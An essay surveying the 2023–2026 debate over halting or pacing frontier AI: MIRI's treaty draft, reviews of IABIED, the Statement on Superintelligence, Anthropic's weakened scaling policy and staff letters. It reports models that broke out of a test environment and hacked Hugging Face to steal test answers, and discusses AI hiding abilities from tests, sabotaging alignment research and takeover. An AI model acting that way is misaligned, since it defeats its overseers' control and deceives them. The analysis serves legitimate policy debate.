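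Other critics would prefer less drastic measures. The Center for AI Policy had proposed a licensing system for powerful AI and emergency powers for the US government to deal with dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues object that licensing a superintelligence cannot make it safe, because regulators do not know how to align one any better than companies do. This is a good argument against licensing superintelligence itself. It is weaker against a regulator that refuses licenses until somebody can show that a system is safe, which would be enforcing something like a halt within one country.

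Some people would rely on defenses instead, such as better protection against cyberattacks and pandemics. MIRI's team supports building these defenses but expects at least one new weapon, perhaps a biological one, to be much easier to use than to stop.

### Whether governments would agree and could check

Many people would welcome a halt but do not expect governments to agree to one. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than any government accepts from nuclear power. They may be right about what leaders ought to do, but nobody knows whether leaders will come to believe the risk is that high. Wildeford and Delaney noted that governments regard training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as unthinkable, and that both attitudes would have to change before sabotage could deter anyone.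 The draft agreement would require a similar change, because its members would have to treat a forbidden training run as a threat to their security.

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between only the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project later proposed pausing first and negotiating afterward. On those estimates, his plan would give diplomats very little time, although American restraint might also make China more willing to talk.

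Verification is a separate difficulty, because two governments could both want a halt and still not trust each other to keep it. Wildeford and Delaney warned that even a slowdown would be hard to verify, and that developers might one day train systems in hidden data centers or across many small sites. MIRI's team relies on the industry's present concentration. A single Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and frontier training takes thousands of AI chips in large buildings that are hard to conceal. This argument is strong for the largest projects but much weaker for small clusters and secret research, and it will become less convincing if training comes to need fewer chips.

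Hendrycks and Khoja thought that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they had a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They used this to argue for deterrence, which they expected to push governments toward inspections. MIRI's draft includes both inspections and penalties, so it meets the objection on paper. The remaining dispute is whether governments would accept inspections because they fear superintelligence or only after their rivals have threatened them.

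### Building the tools without deciding to use them

Preparing for a halt has much more support than a halt itself. Barnett and Scher mainly ask for an off-switch, the ability to halt AI development, because too few people yet support a halt. In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlined the technical measures that would make a coordinated halt possible.

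Delaney recommends research into verification so that governments could enforce a pause if they needed one, and thinks the research is worthwhile whatever one believes about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track where advanced chips are. They propose this for other reasons, but it would also help enforce a halt. In 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked for tools to pace AI research.

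Deterrence by sabotage and MIRI's draft differ on security. For countries to deter one another by sabotage, their AI projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to spy on and damage. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor deterrence should not want data centers to have the best cybersecurity. MIRI's draft would give foreign governments legal access through inspections, so systems would not need to be left open to spies. A government deciding now how well to protect its data centers would have to choose between these approaches, even if it had not decided whether to support a halt.

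## Autumn 2025: Endorsements and public criticism inside the safety field

In September 2025, two months before MIRI published its draft agreement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They wrote that it must become illegal worldwide for companies to keep developing AI as they have been, and they proposed restricting clusters of perhaps as few as eight AI chips. In October the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, released a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence. The book and the statement led many people in AI safety to say publicly whether they wanted a halt.

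### What the book's critics would do instead

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, thought the book's proposal was extremely unlikely to happen and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. If they stopped only the leading companies, slower ones could catch up, and more developers would be racing if work resumed before alignment was solved. He also thought the proposal distracted people from more concrete technical and political work. He suggested that governments that wanted a ban could ban particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks.

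MIRI's Rob Bensinger interpreted MacAskill as wanting governments to stand aside and opposing even the monitoring of AI chips. MacAskill denied both, and wrote in response to Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow AI down in the future would be extremely valuable. He considered the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 percent as an example, and had put it at 1 to 10 percent on a podcast. He favored an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a little.

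But unlike MIRI, he did not want to slow down yet. He often changed his mind about this, and at the time leaned toward thinking that faster progress would be mildly good. He expected AI systems to eventually take over AI research and speed it up enormously. If that happened sooner, he thought, they would have less computing power, so the most dangerous period would last longer and give people more time to react. His best guess was that fully automated research would produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year, but he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump.

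MacAskill also worried that MIRI's message could make people give up, if they believe that only a ban lasting decades could save them and that no such ban will come. He described a conversation with someone who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, but who thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's essay in TIME was a big factor in this person's view. He was undecided about whether MIRI's campaign does more good than harm.

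Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, liked the book better. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) called its first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He recommended the book but thought readers could skip the last part, which contains the policy proposals, because he found incremental measures much more promising.

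Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argued that superintelligence might arrive decades from now, or after researchers have spent years working with fairly powerful AI systems and watching them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also requires that such changes won't affect the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book to support that. He expects the changes to offer many chances to reduce the risk, and thinks most effort should go into using them. He gave much less detail about what was wrong with the policies the book proposed, and a reader asked him to explain why he preferred incremental ones.

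Two other leaders criticized the book's confidence, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found its main claims overconfident and warned that shutting down AI development would have real downsides, but still considered it "a much-needed missing piece". Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, was more hostile. He complained that the book treated doom as a foregone conclusion, diverted attention from other serious risks and left no room for AI's benefits. Mowshowitz replied that the book predicts doom only if somebody builds superintelligence. This answers the first complaint but not the concern about benefits, since any halt would mean losing some of them.

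### Separating the risk from the remedy

How large the risk is and what would reduce it are separate questions, though people's answers to them tend to go together. MacAskill pointed out that someone could logically put the risk at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody with that view.

Suppose the same effort could go into incremental measures that remove a fraction a of the risk of takeover, r, or into a campaign that raises the chance of a halt by q. If a halt would remove a fraction h of the risk, the incremental measures reduce it by ar and the campaign by qhr. Both amounts are proportional to r, so the size of the risk doesn't affect which option is better. Incremental measures are better if a is larger than qh. If they would remove a tenth of the risk and a halt nine-tenths, the campaign has to raise the chance of a halt by about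 11 percentage points to do as much good. The size of the risk does affect how much people should be willing to sacrifice to reduce it.

The disagreement about remedies is mainly about a and q. Bensinger thinks a is close to zero. In a passage that paraphrases a MIRI colleague and mixes in his own views, he wrote that people racing toward superintelligence would make "basically none" of the needed progress on alignment, even with help from AI systems. MacAskill expects researchers to align a system slightly weaker than a human expert, use it to help align the next one, and so on. Bensinger and his colleague doubt that this would work. They think a system clever enough to solve alignment would probably also notice that its goals differ from ours and undermine the research, while a less capable one would get stuck or be confidently wrong.

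Bensinger also does not think gradual progress would help much. He compared an AI system to a general who receives one new soldier a day. Testing the general while he is too weak to stage a coup reveals little about what he will do once he could succeed, however slowly his army grows.

MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do before then, including work with AI assistance, would be insufficient. A reader asked in turn why anyone should be confident that it would be sufficient. But MacAskill's approach only requires the work to lower the risk somewhat, so MIRI has to defend the stronger claim that the work will hardly help. Shlegeris thought the book failed to defend that claim because it ignored the most thoughtful plans for automating alignment research. He conceded that hardly anyone had published those plans, which makes it hard to blame Yudkowsky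 and Soares for not answering them.

On q, Bensinger replied that calling a policy unlikely can help make it unlikely, and that political ideas often seem hopeless until they suddenly gain support. He also doubted that campaigning for regulation and chip monitoring takes much away from other safety work. He argued that people who would want governments to intervene under certain conditions should say so loudly and let others judge whether those conditions hold. Soares made a similar complaint on Twitter. He found it strange that people who gave their own technology a 25 percent chance of killing everyone did not add that the world would be better off if somebody stopped them all.

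MacAskill said he was happy to call the current situation crazy, and that he was somewhat sympathetic to the criticism that his review had not sounded alarmed enough.

In private messages that Bensinger later published, he and Shlegeris tried to work out what MacAskill believed. Bensinger said he cared far more about whether someone thought a slowdown would be good in principle and the companies were behaving irresponsibly than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 percent or at something higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasize a stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that one.

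### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It does not specify who should enforce the prohibition, and it does not call for limits on chips or research.

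The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, October 22, 2025. The total was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement soon afterward, and the Center for AI Safety then reported more than 50,000. The statement's page later listed 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the statement, which is hard to reconcile with 71,390. Both figures are more than twice the number who signed the 2023 pause letter.

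The signers were unusually varied. They included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan.

Several leaders of safety organizations signed the statement and gave their reasons, which Mowshowitz collected in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Soares would have worded it differently but did not want to make too much of small differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, considered it common sense and stressed that it was not a detailed policy. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research thought it would be insane to develop superintelligence under intense competition and with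 so little understanding. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US also signed.

The Center for AI Safety welcomed the statement in its newsletter. That spring, its director, Dan Hendrycks, had argued for deterring superintelligence projects with threats of sabotage rather than halting AI development. The center has since moved closer to the campaigners. It agreed to deliver to lawmakers *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 pledge from Team Human that calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

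A person can sign the statement without thinking that extinction is likely. The first condition is about scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent can see that scientists do not yet agree on this. Shlegeris had written that he would fully support a weaker thesis than the book's, that developers must show that the probability of extinction is extremely low and are not on track to do so. This thesis is close to the first condition. The statement's introduction also lists other reasons for concern, such as people losing their jobs or their freedom.

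Signing also commits a person to less than supporting MIRI's halt does. Mowshowitz signed, although he does not endorse the book's proposals. He read the statement as applying only to projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, so developers could continue to build ordinary AI, and someone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect the prohibition to change little for now. MIRI would stop AI development much earlier. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, but much weaker evidence of support for MIRI's treaty.

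### Who declined, and why

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the new statement. He wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that none of them did, but he did not report their reasons.

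In a reply to Tegmark, someone who appeared to work at OpenAI explained their refusal to sign the statement. They argued that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence and no way to distinguish work on it from work on AI in general. They also argued that a prohibition would probably drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. They wanted thoughtful regulation and encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it.

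Another reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, would happily have signed this one if it had contained only the first condition. The reader objected to making a critical decision depend on public approval, because people had often opposed changes that turned out well. This second condition makes the statement stricter than MIRI's demand in one respect, since without public approval superintelligence would stay illegal even if scientists agreed it was safe.

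Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised the broadest objection. He argued that an effective prohibition would need a global body with enormous power, and that people were signing without having to consider what that would be like. He was especially worried about the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence was safe, because he could not see how researchers would show it was safe without doing the forbidden work. He would have kept quiet if the signers had just said that nobody should ever build it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the conditions were there to reassure people like Ball.

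Tegmark replied that people had called for a ban on child labor before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that such a ban is far easier to implement. MIRI's draft agreement, published the following month, supports both points by showing that people can work out the details after agreeing on the aim, and how much control over chips and research they might then have to accept.

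### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wanted the statement to expose a division that the 2023 statement had hidden. In his account, people in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of competition with China, and want their own company or country to build it first, and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. He said Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines.

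Tegmark did not claim that everyone at the companies belonged to Camp A. One employee had told him that they would sign but feared for their career, so he offered to hold back employees' signatures until an agreed number of their colleagues had also signed. The person who appeared to work at OpenAI replied that signing would not harm anyone's career there and that, as far as they knew, colleagues who had signed a petition for a California AI safety bill had met no hostility.

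Some readers disliked being asked to choose a side. One thought the distinction was real but worried that the title would turn a policy disagreement into a contest between two groups and make more complicated views harder to hold. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls his framing counterproductive. A defender of Tegmark answered that some people in AI safety want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and others do not, so it is dangerous to treat the two groups as allies with a common aim.

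Tegmark's division also leaves out the common position of supporting a coordinated slowdown but opposing pauses by individual companies. One critic wanted people to try hard for global coordination while preparing for it to fail, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. In another discussion, a participant said that many safety workers support a slowdown by governments, or preparations for one at a critical moment, but not a unilateral pause by the more careful companies. METR had given the usual objection to pausing alone in 2023, which is that cautious developers would stop while reckless ones raced ahead.

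This answers Tegmark but is a weak objection to MIRI, which also wants governments to stop everyone together. The remaining disagreement is over how hard to push for that and what to do in the meantime. Some people, such as MacAskill, don't fit well in either camp. He wants governments to be able to slow AI down and to use that power once AI systems automate research, but he leans toward going slightly faster now.

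The labels can also exaggerate the number of opponents. An Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Tegmark's question concludes "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, and the vast majority of its money and influence, is in Camp A. Some funders and company staff may belong there, but funding research instead of a campaign for a halt does not show that someone wants to race.

### Why many safety workers do not endorse PauseAI

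A supporter of a pause asked other people in AI safety why, if so many people would welcome a government slowdown, more of them don't support PauseAI, and received many different answers.

Some critics objected to PauseAI's specific proposals. Its website had suggested that governments require approval to train models above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters, and forbid models likely to score above 86 percent on a standard test of general knowledge unless developers could guarantee their safety. One critic pointed out that even many pessimists consider such models almost harmless, and thought a more lenient proposal would be more likely to become law. Another believed that PauseAI wanted responsible companies to pause unilaterally. Its written proposal asks for a treaty instead, but its protests against individual companies make the mistake understandable.

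Others thought a pause would fail or backfire. One expected that governments could stop only civilian work, so secret military projects would overtake civilian ones in about three years and safety researchers would lose access to the most advanced systems. Another doubted that a frightening accident would ever build support for a pause, because a misaligned AI would do better to sabotage safety research quietly inside the company that made it, and the public might never notice.

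Several respondents were more concerned that asking for a pause would make politicians and companies stop listening to their other requests, such as better safeguards against misbehaving models. One participant who favored a slowdown noted that most technical safety work is useful with or without one, so most researchers had no reason to leave it for campaigning. This explains why they do not work for PauseAI, but not why they do not endorse it, which would take very little time. One supporter suggested that people hold back because protests lack the prestige of research and long policy reports. This supporter felt silly whenever they defended PauseAI US in public.

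PauseAI's style also put some people off. In a 2024 discussion, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a critic called its protests juvenile after watching a video in which demonstrators chanted that particular companies "suck" and that their leaders were reckless. Another critic thought PauseAI was copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that supports it, and compared its protests to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. This critic wanted scientists to agree that superintelligence is dangerous before anyone protests, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence calls for them to agree that it is safe before anyone builds it.

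One participant thought that no organization could be as popular as the general idea of a pause, because any group that acts has to choose demands and tactics that alienate some supporters. Another proposed having ten or more groups with somewhat different aims, all pushing in roughly the same direction. A third objected that the antinuclear movement had worked this way and had mostly succeeded in stopping power plants, which were useful, instead of weapons. The second participant pointed out that the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, but conceded that the collapse of the Soviet Union probably contributed more to this than the movement did.

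## 2026: What safety staff at frontier AI companies asked for

People who preferred conditional pauses to a halt in 2023 had one working example, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which tied further development to safety conditions. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its promise to stop development unilaterally. Five months later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help build the means for a coordinated slowdown.

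### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two lists instead. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its safeguards against biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The second covers measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

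Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it would wait until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Anthropic no longer promises to stop in the situation that people worried about most in 2023, in which rivals are close behind and taking fewer precautions.

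Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on ambiguous test results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Such evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed later. The policy institute RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

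Competition was the other reason. Anthropic repeated the usual objection to pausing alone and added that a careful company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's written policy still defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company would pause development until it had better controls. Google DeepMind had adopted a framework that Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own original policy. But Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

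### What the change does to the case for conditional pauses

Some of what advocates of scaling policies predicted came true. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous requests, which it began using in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within months of the first one. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. This supports Evan Hubinger's argument that voluntary commitments often become law, although requiring developers to publish a plan is much weaker than making them stop.

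Anthropic's promise to stop did not last. Critics had called its first policy an "IOU" because Anthropic had not settled its tests and safeguards for level 4. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, and in 2026 it stopped defining future safeguards by level. A developer is now supposed to make a strong argument that its system is safe, and Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

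MIRI had mainly objected that a dangerous model would hide its abilities from the tests. Anthropic weakened its policy for more ordinary reasons, unclear test results and competition. METR had foreseen the pressure from competition in 2023 and suggested an exception for it, but only as an emergency measure after a company had exhausted the alternatives. Anthropic has made the exception part of its normal policy. There is now much less reason to expect companies to adopt conditional pauses on their own. The case for governments imposing them still holds, because a rule that binds every company removes the fear of falling behind.

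Many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no company's safety commitments could be trusted. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it explained this revision openly. But a promise to stop is meant to bind a company when stopping would hurt it, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to be in that position.

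### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

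A week after that disclosure, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,224 a day later. The signers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that their abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

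The request is close to MIRI's smaller one, for an off-switch, and much further from its halt.

| | Employees' letter | MIRI's off-switch | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | AI progress outruns understanding and control | Human extinction, and lesser AI accidents | Human extinction |
| Action now | Develop technical and governance tools | Track hardware, move advanced work to monitored sites, and settle who can order a stop | Stop frontier development |
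| Who acts | The US government, by supporting an international effort | Governments | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What it covers | Automated AI development | Advanced AI development | Progress toward superintelligence, including research and large training runs |
| When governments would use it | If society needs to buy time | If governments later decide to stop | As soon as possible |
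| How far it goes | Pacing, with no mention of a stop | A complete stop if ordered | A stop until development can proceed safely |

Both the letter and the off-switch would let governments prepare without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They would also need much of the same machinery, because a government cannot limit the speed of AI research without knowing where the chips are and what people are doing with them. But the signers used the word "pace" and did not say whether they wanted a tool for slowing research or for stopping it. The difference matters because a tool that can slow research by half might be useless for stopping it.

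### Who signed, and in what capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language. At those two companies, at least, the letter was therefore not a staff protest against management, which could easily support it because it committed no company to anything.

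Many of the most senior safety staff signed. At Anthropic, they included Jan Leike; Hubinger, who then led work on testing the company's alignment methods; and Ethan Perez, who led an alignment team. At OpenAI, they included Saachi Jain, the head of safety, and Bowen Baker, who managed research on alignment and monitoring. At Google, they included Anca Dragan, the vice president for AI safety and alignment, and the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed.

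These people signed as individuals, so the letter does not establish any safety team's position. It also cannot show what most employees think. By one count on the first evening, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed.

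The signers' personal comments differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. David Clyde, who worked on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated near-term slowdown. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Carroll's view is close to MIRI's, but Peter Wildeford, now at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

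Dean Ball signed as well. In 2025 he had opposed the Statement on Superintelligence because he feared the global body that would enforce it. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing AI down. He thought an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. His signature suggests that the letter drew support from people who had opposed a call for prohibition.

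### MIRI's response

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He was glad that the signers had clearly described the danger of automated research and admitted that society might need to buy time. He objected to the opening, which said that a dramatically better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

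Soares also complained that the signers wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, neither of which he expects to restrain a superintelligence that can improve itself. He would have preferred them to write that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. That option is close to the off-switch, so he faulted the signers' candor more than their request to the government.

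Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". Gretta Duleba had faced the same choice when she wrote MIRI's communications strategy, and had chosen to be blunt. The letter's milder wording attracted signers whom politicians would find hard to dismiss as outsiders. It also let politicians support the letter without believing that AI might kill them.

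It is less clear whether the letter will change American policy. One reader who sometimes talks to policymakers found such letters very useful because they give officials political cover to act. Another doubted that the government would give an international body any control over a key military technology, and recalled that the physicists who built nuclear weapons had little influence when they later opposed them.

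### OpenAI's pause

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Altman said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of its frontier development. Nolan reports that OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

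This unilateral pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its work while its rivals continue. It provides little evidence about whether a company could stop for the years that MIRI thinks alignment would take. The conditional pauses in scaling policies are supposed to stop a company before a dangerous ability causes harm, but OpenAI stopped after its models had broken out. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level, but by late July the company had not confirmed this.

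OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter he had signed. According to Axios, he wrote that he currently believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### A resignation and an estimate of extinction risk

Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and left the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not accuse them of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone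 whether to develop self-improving superintelligence.

Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

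The percentage was Hubinger's personal estimate. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he was describing work he led. In 2023 Paul Christiano had conceded that a company could hardly call itself responsible if it imposed even a 1 percent risk of extinction on everyone. Hubinger's figure is for AI in general, so it does not measure Anthropic's own contribution, but it does make it hard to argue that only people outside the companies worry about extinction.

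### Whether to stay inside

In the autumn, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest case for continuing to build. He had long argued that a careful company can lead others to be more careful too, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. On this view, safety staff who leave give up their influence over their employer and, through it, over the industry.

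Amodei's position on the pace of AI development changed during the year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some people in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions" without enough evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

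Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Studying the alignment of the weak models available then, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. This gives safety researchers a reason to stay at the companies, which have the most advanced models to study. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that a year or two would be enough, and think it would take many years to make the risk very small.

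*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

In November the blogger Scott Alexander, while still supporting advocacy for a global pause, criticized campaigners who focus on persuading companies to stop unilaterally and staff to raise the alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations work. Coxon's resignation, which drew Hubinger's admission, is some evidence that they do. But the July letter carried weight because the signers still worked at the companies,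 and Mowshowitz had urged employees to use that leverage before AI made them less necessary. If everyone who shared Bengio's fears left at once, nobody could organize another letter like it.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the alignment research organization Resolution, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one, in which a company stops its research on new abilities, moves those staff to alignment or products, and resumes if no rival follows. The company would then lose only the time the experiment took. Irving also denied that it is always easier to get a company to promise to stop if others do than to pause alone, because such a promise requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. Anthropic's trouble with its own ambiguous tests suggests he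 is right.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

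Soares, Irving and Max Tegmark signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. People who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger can resent its safety branding as much as people who think it takes the danger too lightly. The signatures are therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about support for a halt.

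The signers also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February change did weaken them, but Anthropic announced it with a long explanation. "Quietly" better describes a change Anthropic made in May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards. It stopped requiring those safeguards to protect against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model, though it recorded this in the policy's list of changes.

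Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei (2026) defended his strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, inspiring rivals to copy them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

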